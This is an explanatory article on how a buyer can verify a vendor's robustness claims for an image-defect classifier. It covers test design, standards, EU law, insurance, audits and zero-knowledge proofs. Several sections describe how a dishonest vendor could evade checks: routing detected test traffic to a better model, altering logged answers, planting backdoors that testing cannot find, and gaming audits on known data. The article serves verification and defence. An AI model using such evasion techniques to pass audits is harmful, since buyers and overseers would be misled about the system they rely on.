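The tester can stop once 374 brackets have failed, because the model can then no longer reach 627 successes. Stopping early doesn't change the probabilities in the table. A model that succeeds on 40% of brackets would fail the test after about 620. Voráček's betting method reduces the number of runs far more. If it needs about 2,000 copies per bracket, roughly its highest average on CIFAR-10, a group would take around 2 million runs, or 40 minutes. The contract would have to name the method and the maximum number of copies instead of the fixed 100,000.

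### Turning "99.9% robust to noise" into a test

If the factory has no reason to fear tampering, a test that takes much less work will do. The vendor could turn its original slogan into a promise that noise changes at most 0.1% of the base classifier's results, averaged over the line's brackets and over noise of a stated distribution. The buyer photographs 10,000 randomly drawn brackets once each, runs the classifier on each image with and without noise, and counts how often the two results differ.

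A model exactly at the promised limit produces ten changed results on average. The chance that it produces four or fewer is 2.9%, and the chance of five or fewer is 6.7%. If the buyer tolerates a 5% risk of accepting such a model, the test can allow at most four changed results. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the promised limit, passes only 44% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the vendor's model needs a true rate of about 0.02%.

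The shortest test, 2,995 brackets with no changed results, gives the buyer almost the same protection. But it is much harsher on the vendor, because a model whose results change 0.02% of the time would pass only 55% of the time. Even the longer test takes only 20,000 runs. The factory should also test defective brackets separately and set a limit on the errors the model makes without noise.

### What the standards say

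The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Part 2, published in August 2023, covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated it for comment as a draft dated 8 December 2025. The draft is not yet an International Standard and can change without notice, so a contract that relies on it should attach the exact text, and the buyer should check whether a final edition has replaced it.

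Much of the draft supports the clauses above. It requires the developer to specify the disturbances and their intensity, and to set and justify a threshold before the assessment. The tester must try disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A tilted bracket under a dim lamp would be one such combination. After a change in numerical precision or in the software and hardware, someone should check that the model still meets its thresholds. During operation, the user must regularly collect representative data and test the model against the same thresholds.

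The draft sets no threshold, sample size or confidence level. It lets the threshold depend on the task, the use case and good practice, which is reasonable for a document that covers both speech recognition and factory cameras.

Its decision rule is harder to defend because it counts a system as robust if the *measured* failure rate is below the threshold, with no allowance for chance. This is the face-value rule from the table, under which a model whose true failure rate equals the threshold passes about half the time. A buyer who adopts the draft should therefore add a confidence level.

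The draft also proposes measuring adversarial robustness by the share of inputs on which known attacks succeed, but a low share may only mean that the attacks were weak. None of the 18 works in its bibliography is about randomized smoothing, so the draft is more useful for failure rates than for certificates. Some of its other measures, such as the curvature of a network's outputs, are suitable only for comparing models, and ISO/IEC advise against using them to decide whether a single model passes.

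### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act (text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Vendors must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds, and it leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to be developed with the Commission's encouragement.

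The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of them. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

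Missing standards are a major reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. According to the new regulation, the late preparation of these standards is one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement should give companies access to the standards before the requirements start. Until a harmonised standard on robustness exists, a vendor who claims to "comply with Article 15" has told the buyer almost nothing about how the model performs.

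The factory's classifier may not fall under these rules. Under the new regulation, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component. This would cover a classifier that inspects brackets for bookshelves. The exemption does not apply if a failure of the system would endanger health or safety, as it might with brackets for car seats. Even then, whether the system is high-risk also depends on what product it belongs to and whether that product needs an outside assessment.

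If the inspection system counts as machinery, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The regulation that made this change also requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

One provision could help buyers who build the model into their own high-risk product, because it requires them and their supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. It doesn't help a factory that only uses the system, and it doesn't apply to machinery.

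Public bodies in the EU can start from model contract clauses for buying AI, but the parties fill in the accuracy levels themselves in an annex. A public buyer therefore has to choose its own radius, pass mark and sample size, just as the factory does.

### Warranties and insurance

A guarantee is worth more if somebody pays when it fails. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguishes two kinds of insurance. In the first, the vendor guarantees performance to the customer and insures itself against having to pay out. In the second, the company that uses the AI insures itself against specified kinds of underperformance. The second kind is attractive to the factory because the claim does not depend on the vendor still being in business.

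Such cover dates back to at least 2018, when the reinsurer Munich Re issued its first AI policy, for an anti-fraud model (Munich Re, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In February 2026, Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic began offering AI vendors up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover against losses from defined performance failures (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

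The insurers do not supply a number either. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold is "not a one-size-fits-all number". Mosaic sets it for each risk, based on the model and the vendor's guarantee to the customer. A vague guarantee therefore gives the insurer little basis for setting a threshold.

Buyers should also check which losses count. Mosaic's policy pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, not after a cyberattack, so the factory can't assume it covers losses from doctored images. Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses, which fits scrapped brackets and complaints better than a lawsuit over an injury. For a company's other policies, Chubb warns that wordings vary considerably, for example on whether an AI error falls under "professional services".

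A warranty needs its own pass mark, because the burden of proof moves from the vendor, who had to show at acceptance that the model was good enough, to the buyer, who has to show that it no longer is. Suppose the factory tests 1,000 new defective brackets every quarter. If the warranty paid out whenever the score fell below 600, a model still at exactly 60% would trigger a payment in almost half of the tests. Lowering the trigger to 573 or fewer reduces that to 4.4% of tests, but the chance of at least one undeserved payment over three years is still 42%. For a model at 62%, the three-year chance is below 2%, which gives the vendor another reason to promise less than the model can do.

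The same trigger detects real deterioration fairly well. If a new lamp or a worn die lowers the model's success rate to 55%, the next quarterly test has a 93% chance of detecting it. For a drop to 58%, the chance is only about a third. To detect smaller drops more reliably, the factory can test more brackets each quarter or combine several quarters' results under a rule fixed in advance in the contract.

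## What a buyer can verify with each kind of access

The factory runs the vendor's model on images it chooses, both in its acceptance test and in its quarterly warranty checks. Some buyers receive only a report, and others can send images to the vendor's server but never hold a copy of the model. The table lists what a buyer can verify in each case without assuming the vendor is honest.

| Access | What the buyer can establish | What the buyer takes on trust | Procedure |
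|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's report | Whether the figures contradict one another | That the vendor ran the test, and ran it on this model | Recalculate the figures |
| Test logs | Whether the figures follow from the recorded answers | That the model gave those answers | Regenerate the noise and recount the votes |
| Queries | A certificate for any image the buyer chooses | That the service treats each call separately and keeps the same model | Add noise, count the votes, and check later for a changed model |
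| The weights | The same certificates, for a model that can't change unnoticed | How the vendor trained the model, and how it reacts to changes beyond the certified radius | Run every test on the buyer's own computer |
| An auditor inside the vendor | How the vendor trained, chose and tested the model | That the vendor shows the auditor everything relevant | Inspect the records, repeat the tests and publish the result |

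### The vendor's report

A buyer with only a report can check it for inconsistent figures. No radius can exceed the maximum for the stated σ, α and number of noise samples. For a single classifier, certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. Each percentage must also correspond to a whole number of test images. A vendor can't have certified 61.3% of 500 images, because 306 images make 61.2% and 307 make 61.4%.

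A report that passes these checks still establishes very little, because its arithmetic can be correct even if the provider cheated. In *OATH*, a study of fairness audits, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) describe two ways to do this. The provider can assemble an easy dataset for the audit, or use one model during the audit and another in service.

The buyer must place the same trust in a vendor who runs the smoothing itself and sends a radius with every answer. If a bracket's result comes with a radius of 0.57, the buyer can't tell whether the vendor counted 100,000 votes or made the number up. The buyer can attack the system inside the claimed radius, and a confirmed adversarial example would refute the claim. But a failed search proves only that one attack didn't work. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attackers later broke many defences that had survived earlier attacks.

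### Stored test logs

A useful log contains the test images with their labels, the seed for the noise, and the model's answer to every noisy copy. With two classes, each answer takes one bit, so the 100,100 answers for one bracket fit into 13 kilobytes and those for 2,000 brackets into 25 megabytes. A vendor therefore can't cite file size as a reason to withhold the answers.

The buyer uses the log as follows:

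1. Regenerate the noisy copies from the seed and measure their standard deviation.
2. Count the votes, keeping the 100 copies that chose the class apart from the 100,000 that gave the bound.
3. Recompute every bound and radius.
4. Count errors and abstentions separately for defective and sound brackets, and look for near-duplicate images.

Recounting the recorded answers exposes arithmetic mistakes, reused noise samples and missing abstentions, but a vendor can still invent the answers. Suppose the model labels 97% of a cracked bracket's noisy copies "defective", which supports a radius of 0.47 at σ = 0.25. A vendor who needs a radius of 0.5 could change 2% of the recorded answers to "defective", and the recount would then confirm a false radius of 0.57.

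Someone who can run the model can catch this by repeating a random sample of the logged calls. For that bracket, repeating 149 calls gives a 95% chance of finding at least one changed answer. If the vendor did the same to one bracket in ten, 0.2% of the answers in the whole log are false, and about 1,500 random repeats are enough for the same chance. The number of repeats needed depends on the share of false answers, not on the length of the log. Similarly, in Franzese and colleagues' audit, the number of answers the auditor must verify stays roughly constant as the service answers more queries.

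The log is also weaker evidence if the vendor picked the seed, so a buyer who can't run the model should at least supply the seed after the vendor has finalized the model.

### Queries, with the buyer adding the noise

Query access means that the buyer can send any image and receive a class. That is enough for a certificate that doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty about the network. The argument has four premises:

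1. The smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, including a random one.
2. The buyer draws the noise, and so knows its distribution and knows that the vendor had no influence on it.
3. Each answer depends only on the image in that call, apart from any fresh randomness inside the model, and the same model answers throughout.
4. The buyer counts the votes and computes a lower bound on *p*_A, which is too high with probability at most α.

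It follows that the buyer's certificate for an image is false with probability at most α, whoever built the network and whatever they intended.

A vendor can try to get round this by building a network that detects heavy noise and then always outputs "defective". Its certificates will be true, as they are for any constant classifier, but it will misclassify every sound bracket in the test. Building a network that does well on noisy images and badly on clean ones won't help the vendor either, because the smoothed classifier only runs the network on noisy images.

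In daily use, the factory also has to run the vote itself. It makes 100 noisy copies of each camera image, sends them to the vendor's model and applies PREDICT to the outputs.

Some vendors may offer only the final result of the vote. The buyer can then treat the whole service as a random base classifier, add its own noise and count abstentions as votes against the class. But each of the 100,000 answers requires the vendor to run its model 100 times, and the images carry both the buyer's noise and the vendor's, which will usually lower accuracy. Negotiating access to the base classifier is much better.

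### When the premises fail

The mathematics and the buyer's own work establish everything the guarantee needs except the premise that one model produces each answer separately. A cache or session memory can violate this premise by accident. A dishonest vendor could also notice that thousands of incoming images resemble the same bracket, infer that a certification is under way and send those calls to a better model.

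The buyer can make this deception harder by mixing noisy copies of many brackets in random order. A factory that runs its own vote on the belt already sends a million noisy images a day, so noise alone doesn't reveal the test. The number of copies per bracket still might, because a certificate with a fixed sample uses 100,000 and daily use only 100. A betting test that stops after one or two thousand copies is less conspicuous and takes less computation. The deception remains possible as long as the vendor's computer processes the calls.

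The certificate still holds if the vendor's server sends each call at random to one of two versions of the model in fixed proportions, because the two versions together form a random base classifier, which the theorem covers. The certificate loses its meaning if the proportions change during or after the test.

The cost can also be prohibitive. If the vendor charges a tenth of a cent per call, one certificate costs about $100 and a test on 2,000 brackets about $200,000. At 50 calls a second, that test would take 46 days. Noisy images compress poorly, so each certificate also requires sending about 5 gigabytes of images. Voráček's betting method, at about 2,000 copies per bracket, would reduce the whole test to $4,000 and 22 hours. Voting would still cost $1,000 a day at the same price. Before signing a contract for a smoothed classifier, a factory should therefore agree on a bulk price or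 on a copy of the model that runs on its own premises.

### The order of a sound test

A vendor who sees the test images or the noise before fixing the model can tune the model to them. A buyer who sees the answers before fixing the images can swap in harder brackets, or try several seeds and submit the worst result. The order of the steps prevents both:

1. The vendor fixes the model, gives the buyer a digital fingerprint of every file, and leaves a sealed copy with an auditor.
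2. Both sides sign the test rule, with the sample sizes, α and the pass mark.
3. The buyer draws fresh brackets, photographs and labels them, and draws a random seed for the noise.
4. The buyer sends the vendor a fingerprint of the images, labels and seed, and keeps the contents secret.
5. The buyer generates the noisy copies, sends them in random order and records each answer with its time.
6. Both sides sign a fingerprint of the finished log.
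7. The auditor receives the log, images and seed, regenerates the noisy copies and reruns a random sample of them on the sealed model.

The fingerprints serve as cryptographic commitments. According to Franzese and colleagues, a commitment must be binding, meaning that anyone who later changes the contents will fail the check, and hiding, meaning that the other side learns nothing about the contents from it. An ordinary file fingerprint hides its contents only if nobody can guess them, so the buyer's file should include a long random seed of, say, 256 bits. In Franzese and colleagues' system, clients also commit to their queries so that the provider can't alter its records before the audit.

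If the calls go to the vendor's server, the images stay secret only until the test begins. The vendor can average the 100,000 noisy copies of a bracket's image to reconstruct the original almost exactly, so the next test needs new brackets.

### Checking that the interface still serves the tested model

The vendor may replace the model after the acceptance test, perhaps with a compressed version that is cheaper to run. A buyer who holds the files can check for this by comparing their fingerprints, while one who sees only the model's answers needs a statistical test.

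An image classifier is comparatively easy to check because, apart from rounding, it always gives the same answer to the same file. The buyer stores the noisy image copies and their answers from the acceptance test, later resends some of the copies, and counts the answers that changed. Suppose rounding changes 0.05% of answers when the model is the same, and a compressed substitute changes 0.5%.

| Share of calls the substitute answers | Copies resent | Alarm at | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
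|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 5 changed answers | 0.4% | 3% |
| 20%, at random | 2,000 | 5 changed answers | 0.4% | 85% |
| 20%, at random | 20,000 | 18 changed answers | 1.4% | 2% |

If a vendor substitutes the model on only a fifth of calls, the buyer has to send ten times as many copies. Even 20,000 runs take less than half a minute at the speed Chen and colleagues measured.

The repeated files are a weakness. Random noisy copies otherwise never repeat, so a vendor who keeps old files can recognise the repeats and return the old answers. If an auditor holds a sealed copy of the model, the auditor can use it to compute the right answers to new images, so the buyer doesn't need to repeat any.

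Without a reference copy, the buyer can compare new vote shares with those from the original test. Suppose the original test classified 60% of 100,000 noisy copies of a bracket image as "defective". To detect a shift of two percentage points with 95% probability, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the buyer needs about 8,500 new noisy copies of the same image. If the substitute answers only a fifth of calls, the shift shrinks to 0.4 points. Even with unlimited new copies, the buyer would then detect it only 73% of the time, because 100,000 votes are too few to estimate the original share precisely enough. To reach 95%, the buyer would have to combine results from several brackets.

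Most published tests of this kind are for language models. A language model's answers to the same question usually vary, so the tester compares distributions of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test of whether answers from the interface and from a reference model could come from the same distribution. The paper's public dataset contains a million answers from five models, including some from compressed versions of those models.

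The method has worked poorly against a vendor who tries to hide the change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it with a false-alarm rate of 5%. For smaller models, it detected compressed substitutes less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, which is no better than chance. It did better on larger models, but detection fell to about 5% there too when the substitute answered only a randomly chosen 20% of queries. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so an alarm doesn't prove fraud.

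*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed for such evasive vendors. For each question, the tester gets one answer from the interface and many from a reference copy, scores them all, and notes where the interface's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The paper allows for a vendor whose probability of substituting another model varies from query to query, and recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic so that the vendor can't pick out the test. The factory's vendor could likewise use the cheap model only for brackets that look easy, so the factory should check images from the normal range of production as well as difficult ones.

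### The weights

With the model's files, the buyer can run CERTIFY on its own computer. The vendor can then no longer recognise a test, switch models during it or charge by the call. The buyer can also use methods that need more than a class label, including attacks guided by the model's scores, multilevel splitting for rare failures, and deterministic certificates if the network is suitable.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that some planted weaknesses can't be found by any feasible amount of testing and that, for certain training methods, even examining all the weights won't reveal them. So a buyer who attacks the base classifier and finds nothing can't conclude that it is robust.

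The paper's answer is to neutralise a weakness at the time of use instead of searching for it. The user adds Gaussian noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the exact average over all possible noise can change by at most

*e*√2/σ ≈ 3.84/σ

for each unit of ℓ2 distance between two inputs. This holds for any network, including one that a dishonest vendor designed. It is the same idea as buyer-run smoothing, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives much larger radii. For the cracked bracket with 99% agreement, 3.84/σ guarantees an unchanged majority only up to a distance of about 0.06, whereas the certified radius is 0.57.

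Goldwasser and colleagues also bound the loss of accuracy, but only if the right answer changes slowly as the image changes. If it changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, averaging adds at most 2*L*σ√*d* to the average error, where *d* is the number of pixels. For the factory's images at σ = 0.25, that is 112*L*, which is too loose to be useful for hairline cracks. The buyer doesn't need this bound, because the robustness holds regardless. The buyer can smooth an untrusted model and measure whether it is still accurate enough.

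The guarantee from Goldwasser and colleagues covers only changes within the radius. It does not protect against a planted weakness that responds to changes much larger than σ if those changes go unnoticed. A vendor who knows σ can design a weakness this way, and the factory can hardly keep σ secret, because the vendor has to train the model on noise of about the same strength. The factory therefore still needs other protections against larger changes, such as signed image files.

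### An auditor inside the vendor

A buyer needs access to the vendor's records and staff to check whether test images were in the training data, how many models the vendor tried before choosing this one, and whether it left out an unfavourable test. An auditor with that access can compare fingerprints of training and test images, read the full history of test runs and repeat a few of them. The buyer still has to trust that the records are complete and that the auditor can report what it finds.

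Two AI companies agreed terms for such access in late 2026. The assessors examine language models for dangerous behaviour rather than image classifiers for robustness, but the agreements raise the same problems of access and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators therefore study the material and publish evidence and conclusions.

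Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, from October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish.

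In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, who have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will disclose which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

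Another assessor, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the publication rules quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Critics consider the access too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

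The auditor's right to describe what it could not see seems the most useful of these terms for a factory, because the vendor will always have some secrets. The factory should choose and pay the auditor. The contract should let the vendor redact only named items, such as the weights and the training recipe, and should not let it redact the number of test attempts, the success counts or the list of records it withheld.

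## Cryptographic proofs for models the buyer may not see

Some vendors won't show their weights even to an auditor. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, add that an auditor whom both sides trust is hard to find and that audits are expensive. The factory has no reason to rely on a report without supporting evidence. If it queries the vendor's server instead, it has to assume that the same model answers every query. Cryptography can make that assumption unnecessary, because the vendor can commit to a model without revealing it and then prove that this model produced the answers.

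### A proof for one bracket

The vendor first commits to the weights with a fingerprint that hides them but prevents the vendor from switching models later. The vendor then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a public statement is true, such as "the committed model labels this image defective", without revealing anything else to the factory. An honest vendor can always produce a convincing proof, and a dishonest vendor with realistic computing power can't convince the factory of a false statement.

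For one bracket, the procedure is as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the commitment and the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers.
2. The factory sends an image.
3. The vendor runs the model and commits to every intermediate result as well.
4. The vendor proves that each result follows from the earlier ones, and that the weights match the commitment.
5. The factory runs a checking program, which accepts or rejects the proof.

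The factory can check step 4 without seeing the numbers by testing a polynomial at a few random points. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that proof software rewrites a calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime, and encodes the intermediate results in this polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false one almost never passes. With a degree of one million and a 254-bit prime, the chance that they agree at a random point is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰. If a hash function picks the points, anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the vendor.

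Neural networks also contain steps that are neither additions nor multiplications. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vendor can prove such a step by showing that its input and output appear together in a public table. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues describe another method, which proves that *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*. The vendor shows that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, so *c* equals *a* or *b*, and that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. When *a* is zero, *c* is the ReLU of *b*.

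Most proof systems reveal the model's architecture. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to hide it too, with little added overhead.

### Proving a smoothing certificate

To prove a smoothing certificate, the vendor has to prove one model's votes on 100,000 noisy copies, and neither side may steer the noise. This would take six steps:

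1. The vendor commits to the model.
2. The factory supplies the image and commits to a random number. The vendor announces a random number of its own, the factory reveals the first one, and the sum of the two is the seed.
3. Both sides generate the same noisy copies from the seed.
4. The vendor runs the model on every copy and proves each run.
5. The vendor proves how many copies came out as "defective".
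6. The factory computes the lower bound on *p*_A and the radius from this count.

The seed is random if at least one side chose its number at random. The vendor announces its number without knowing the factory's, which the factory can no longer change. Step 5 needs a proof only if the vendor wants to hide the individual votes, for instance because a buyer could use them to train a copy of the model. Otherwise the factory can count the votes itself.

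Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use random numbers to fix the order of the training data, and take them from a public source of time-stamped random bits or from a hash function. For smoothing, however, a seed computed by hashing the vendor's own commitment would be unsafe. A commitment includes random padding, so the vendor could change the padding, get a new seed and recount the votes in private until a false certificate came up by chance. At α = 0.001 this might take only about 1,000 attempts, or 32 hours at 115 seconds each, and the vendor would have to prove only the last attempt.

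Even if the seed is chosen honestly, the proof doesn't reduce α. It shows that the count is almost certainly correct, but the count still comes from a sample of the noise.

### What 100,000 proved runs cost

*zkComposer* (2026) reports that proving one run of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 24.63 seconds. Splitting the proof into five parts reduced this to 9.84 seconds. Franzese and colleagues put the time for ResNet-101, a much deeper network, at around nine minutes per run with an older system. The table shows these times multiplied by the number of runs needed for one bracket.

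| Network | One run | 100,000 runs | 2,000 runs | 688 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one proof | 24.63 seconds | 28.5 days | 13.7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| AlexNet, five parts | 9.84 seconds | 11.4 days | 5.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| ResNet-101, older system | 9 minutes | 1.7 years | 12.5 days | 4.3 days |

At 11.4 days per bracket, an acceptance test on 2,000 brackets would take 62 years. Each five-part AlexNet proof is 734 kilobytes, so the proofs for one bracket would take up 73 gigabytes.

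Voráček's betting method uses about 2,000 copies per bracket, which cuts the time to hours. The vendor can cut it further by proving only a random sample of the runs, as Franzese and colleagues do in their fairness audits. Suppose the vendor runs the model on all 100,000 copies without proofs and commits to the answers. The factory then picks 688 copies at random, and the vendor proves those runs. If more than 1% of the answers were false, the chance that all 688 proofs succeed would be below 0.1%. The factory therefore deducts 1,000 votes, in case that many answers are false. For the cracked bracket, that leaves 98,000 votes of 100,000, and the certified radius falls from 0.57 to 0.51. The total error probability rises to 0.2%. A test on 2,000 brackets would still take about five months on one such machine, though the vendor could divide the work among many.

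Much faster proofs exist, but their security is less well founded. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, for a language model with seven billion parameters, its new system proved one run in about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier cryptographic system. The new system's security depends on an assumption about how neural networks behave, and its proofs contain some of the model's weights.

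The closest existing work to a proved sampling test is an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025). Han generates inputs from verifiable randomness and proves that the model was run correctly on them, which avoids the heavy computation of exact verification. In experiments on synthetic multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, the system could distinguish fair models from unfair ones. This supports the basic idea but doesn't show that the method would be practical for a vendor to use on a real image classifier.

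Proved runs on random inputs also show only how often the model fails under noise. To show protection against an attacker, the vendor would have to add the smoothing theorem and a vote. No published system appears to have proved a smoothing certificate for a network of practical size. Supporting the weaker claim that noise changes at most 0.1% of results would take 2,995 proved runs without a failure, or about 8 hours at AlexNet's proving speed.

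### Proving a bound instead of many runs

A deterministic certificate needs no noise samples, so the vendor can prove it once per image. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called PANDA. PANDA produces an ℓ∞ certificate using CROWN, a form of bound propagation that encloses each layer's output between linear functions of the input.

The largest networks tested with PANDA have 2.9 million parameters and classify handwritten digits. With ReLU activations, producing a proof took an average of 226 seconds on a single processor core, and checking it took 9.6 seconds. With two smoother activation functions, proofs took about 330 seconds to produce and 14 seconds to check. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only networks with about 100 parameters. On a digit network with one layer of 20 hidden neurons, FairProof either ran for more than an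 hour or ran out of memory, while PANDA took 23 seconds.

PANDA is fast partly because checking a bound takes less work than finding it. Suppose the input to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3. CROWN uses a straight line that lies on or above ReLU over this range, and the line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) does. Since ReLU never bends downwards, the vendor only has to prove that the line meets ReLU at both ends of the range.

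For an S-shaped function, finding a good bounding line means solving an equation by repeated approximation. PANDA finds the line outside the proof, then proves a few comparisons to check it. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where both have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two such points, so four comparisons cover every point in the range. The vendor can't cheat by choosing a bad line, because any line that passes the check gives a valid bound, though perhaps a loose one.

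*FairZK* (2025) similarly saves work by proving a fairness bound from the model's parameters and aggregated information about the inputs, instead of proving each of the model's answers.

On the largest ReLU network, PANDA's proofs still take about 500 times as long as running CROWN without a proof. If the factory's classifier were as small as the digit network, proofs for 1,000 brackets would take 63 hours, at 226 seconds each. But the factory's images have 50,176 pixels, so a first layer of 1,024 neurons, each connected to every pixel, would alone have 51 million weights, nearly 18 times as many as the whole digit network.

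### What quantization does to the claim

Proof software works with whole numbers, but neural networks normally use fractions. Quantization converts them by multiplying each number by a scaling factor and rounding the result. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.12345 becomes 123. PANDA uses 14-bit numbers in most tests. The vendor also has to prove every rounding step, which it can do by committing to the remainder and showing that it is small enough.

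These small errors matter for a deterministic bound. Zhong and colleagues prove that the rounded calculation satisfies PANDA's conditions, but they have not proved that satisfying them makes the quantized network robust, let alone the original one. In their tests, the bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 0.3% for most ReLU networks and by up to 6.3% for networks with S-shaped activation functions. For one tiny network with 8-bit numbers, the difference was 12.6%.

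Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA only on images that CROWN had certified, and PANDA certified them all. This test could reveal lost certificates, but not whether PANDA would issue false ones. The researchers point to a rival system, Azkaban, that provably allows for rounding errors, but PANDA is faster and its proofs are much smaller. Until PANDA has a similar allowance for rounding errors, a buyer could require the bound to hold with a margin well above the observed differences.

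Proving that each layer is approximately right avoids exact whole-number arithmetic, but *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that such proofs don't combine into a guarantee for the final output.

Quantization causes less trouble for smoothing because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a quantized one. Rounding inside the network therefore doesn't invalidate the quantized model's certificate. Rounding errors in the noisy copies can still invalidate it, so both sides must add the noise in whole grey levels. The belt must also run the same quantized model, or the vendor must correct the radius for disagreements between the two versions.

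For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues measured PANDA's published timings using versions of the cryptographic components that do not hide the model's weights. They expect versions that hide the weights to take longer by a small constant factor, and they warn against using the current code to protect a confidential model.

A factory may also want to hide its images, for example because they show an unreleased part. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) have the buyer and vendor compute the bound together. The vendor doesn't see the image or the radius, and the buyer doesn't see the model. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that this method assumes the vendor's server follows the protocol, which is what a suspicious buyer doubts.

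### Valid proofs about the wrong data

A vendor can give a valid proof of a high score and still sell a bad model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a model can pass a cryptographic audit with more than 99% accuracy on the audit data, yet score below 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography works as intended, but the proof covers only a fixed set of data, which the vendor knew before committing to the model. In some of their experiments, knowing a small part of that set was enough. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data don't reliably expose the deception.

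They examined nine earlier schemes for certifying accuracy, fairness or privacy and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable as published. The other three are not described in enough detail for a firm verdict, but would be vulnerable if used with the public test data their designers suggest. FairProof and the system of Franzese and colleagues are among the three schemes that are not vulnerable.

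The same problem applies to proofs of robustness, though Luck and colleagues did not examine them. Each PANDA proof concerns one image that both sides know. A vendor who knew all the test images in advance could present valid certificates for them and still sell a model that does badly on other brackets.

Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of a secure audit. Let *h* be the model and let *f*(*h*, *S*) equal 1 if the model passes on a dataset *S*. The vulnerable schemes prove only that *f* equals 1 for the audit set. The new definition concerns

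P[ *f*(*h*, *S*) = 1 ] for a fresh *S* from the same distribution,

and requires this probability to exceed a stated level. An audit is secure if a vendor passes exactly when the model has the desired property on the whole distribution, apart from a small error that the auditor can calculate. For the factory, *f* could stand for at least 627 successes on 1,000 defective brackets.

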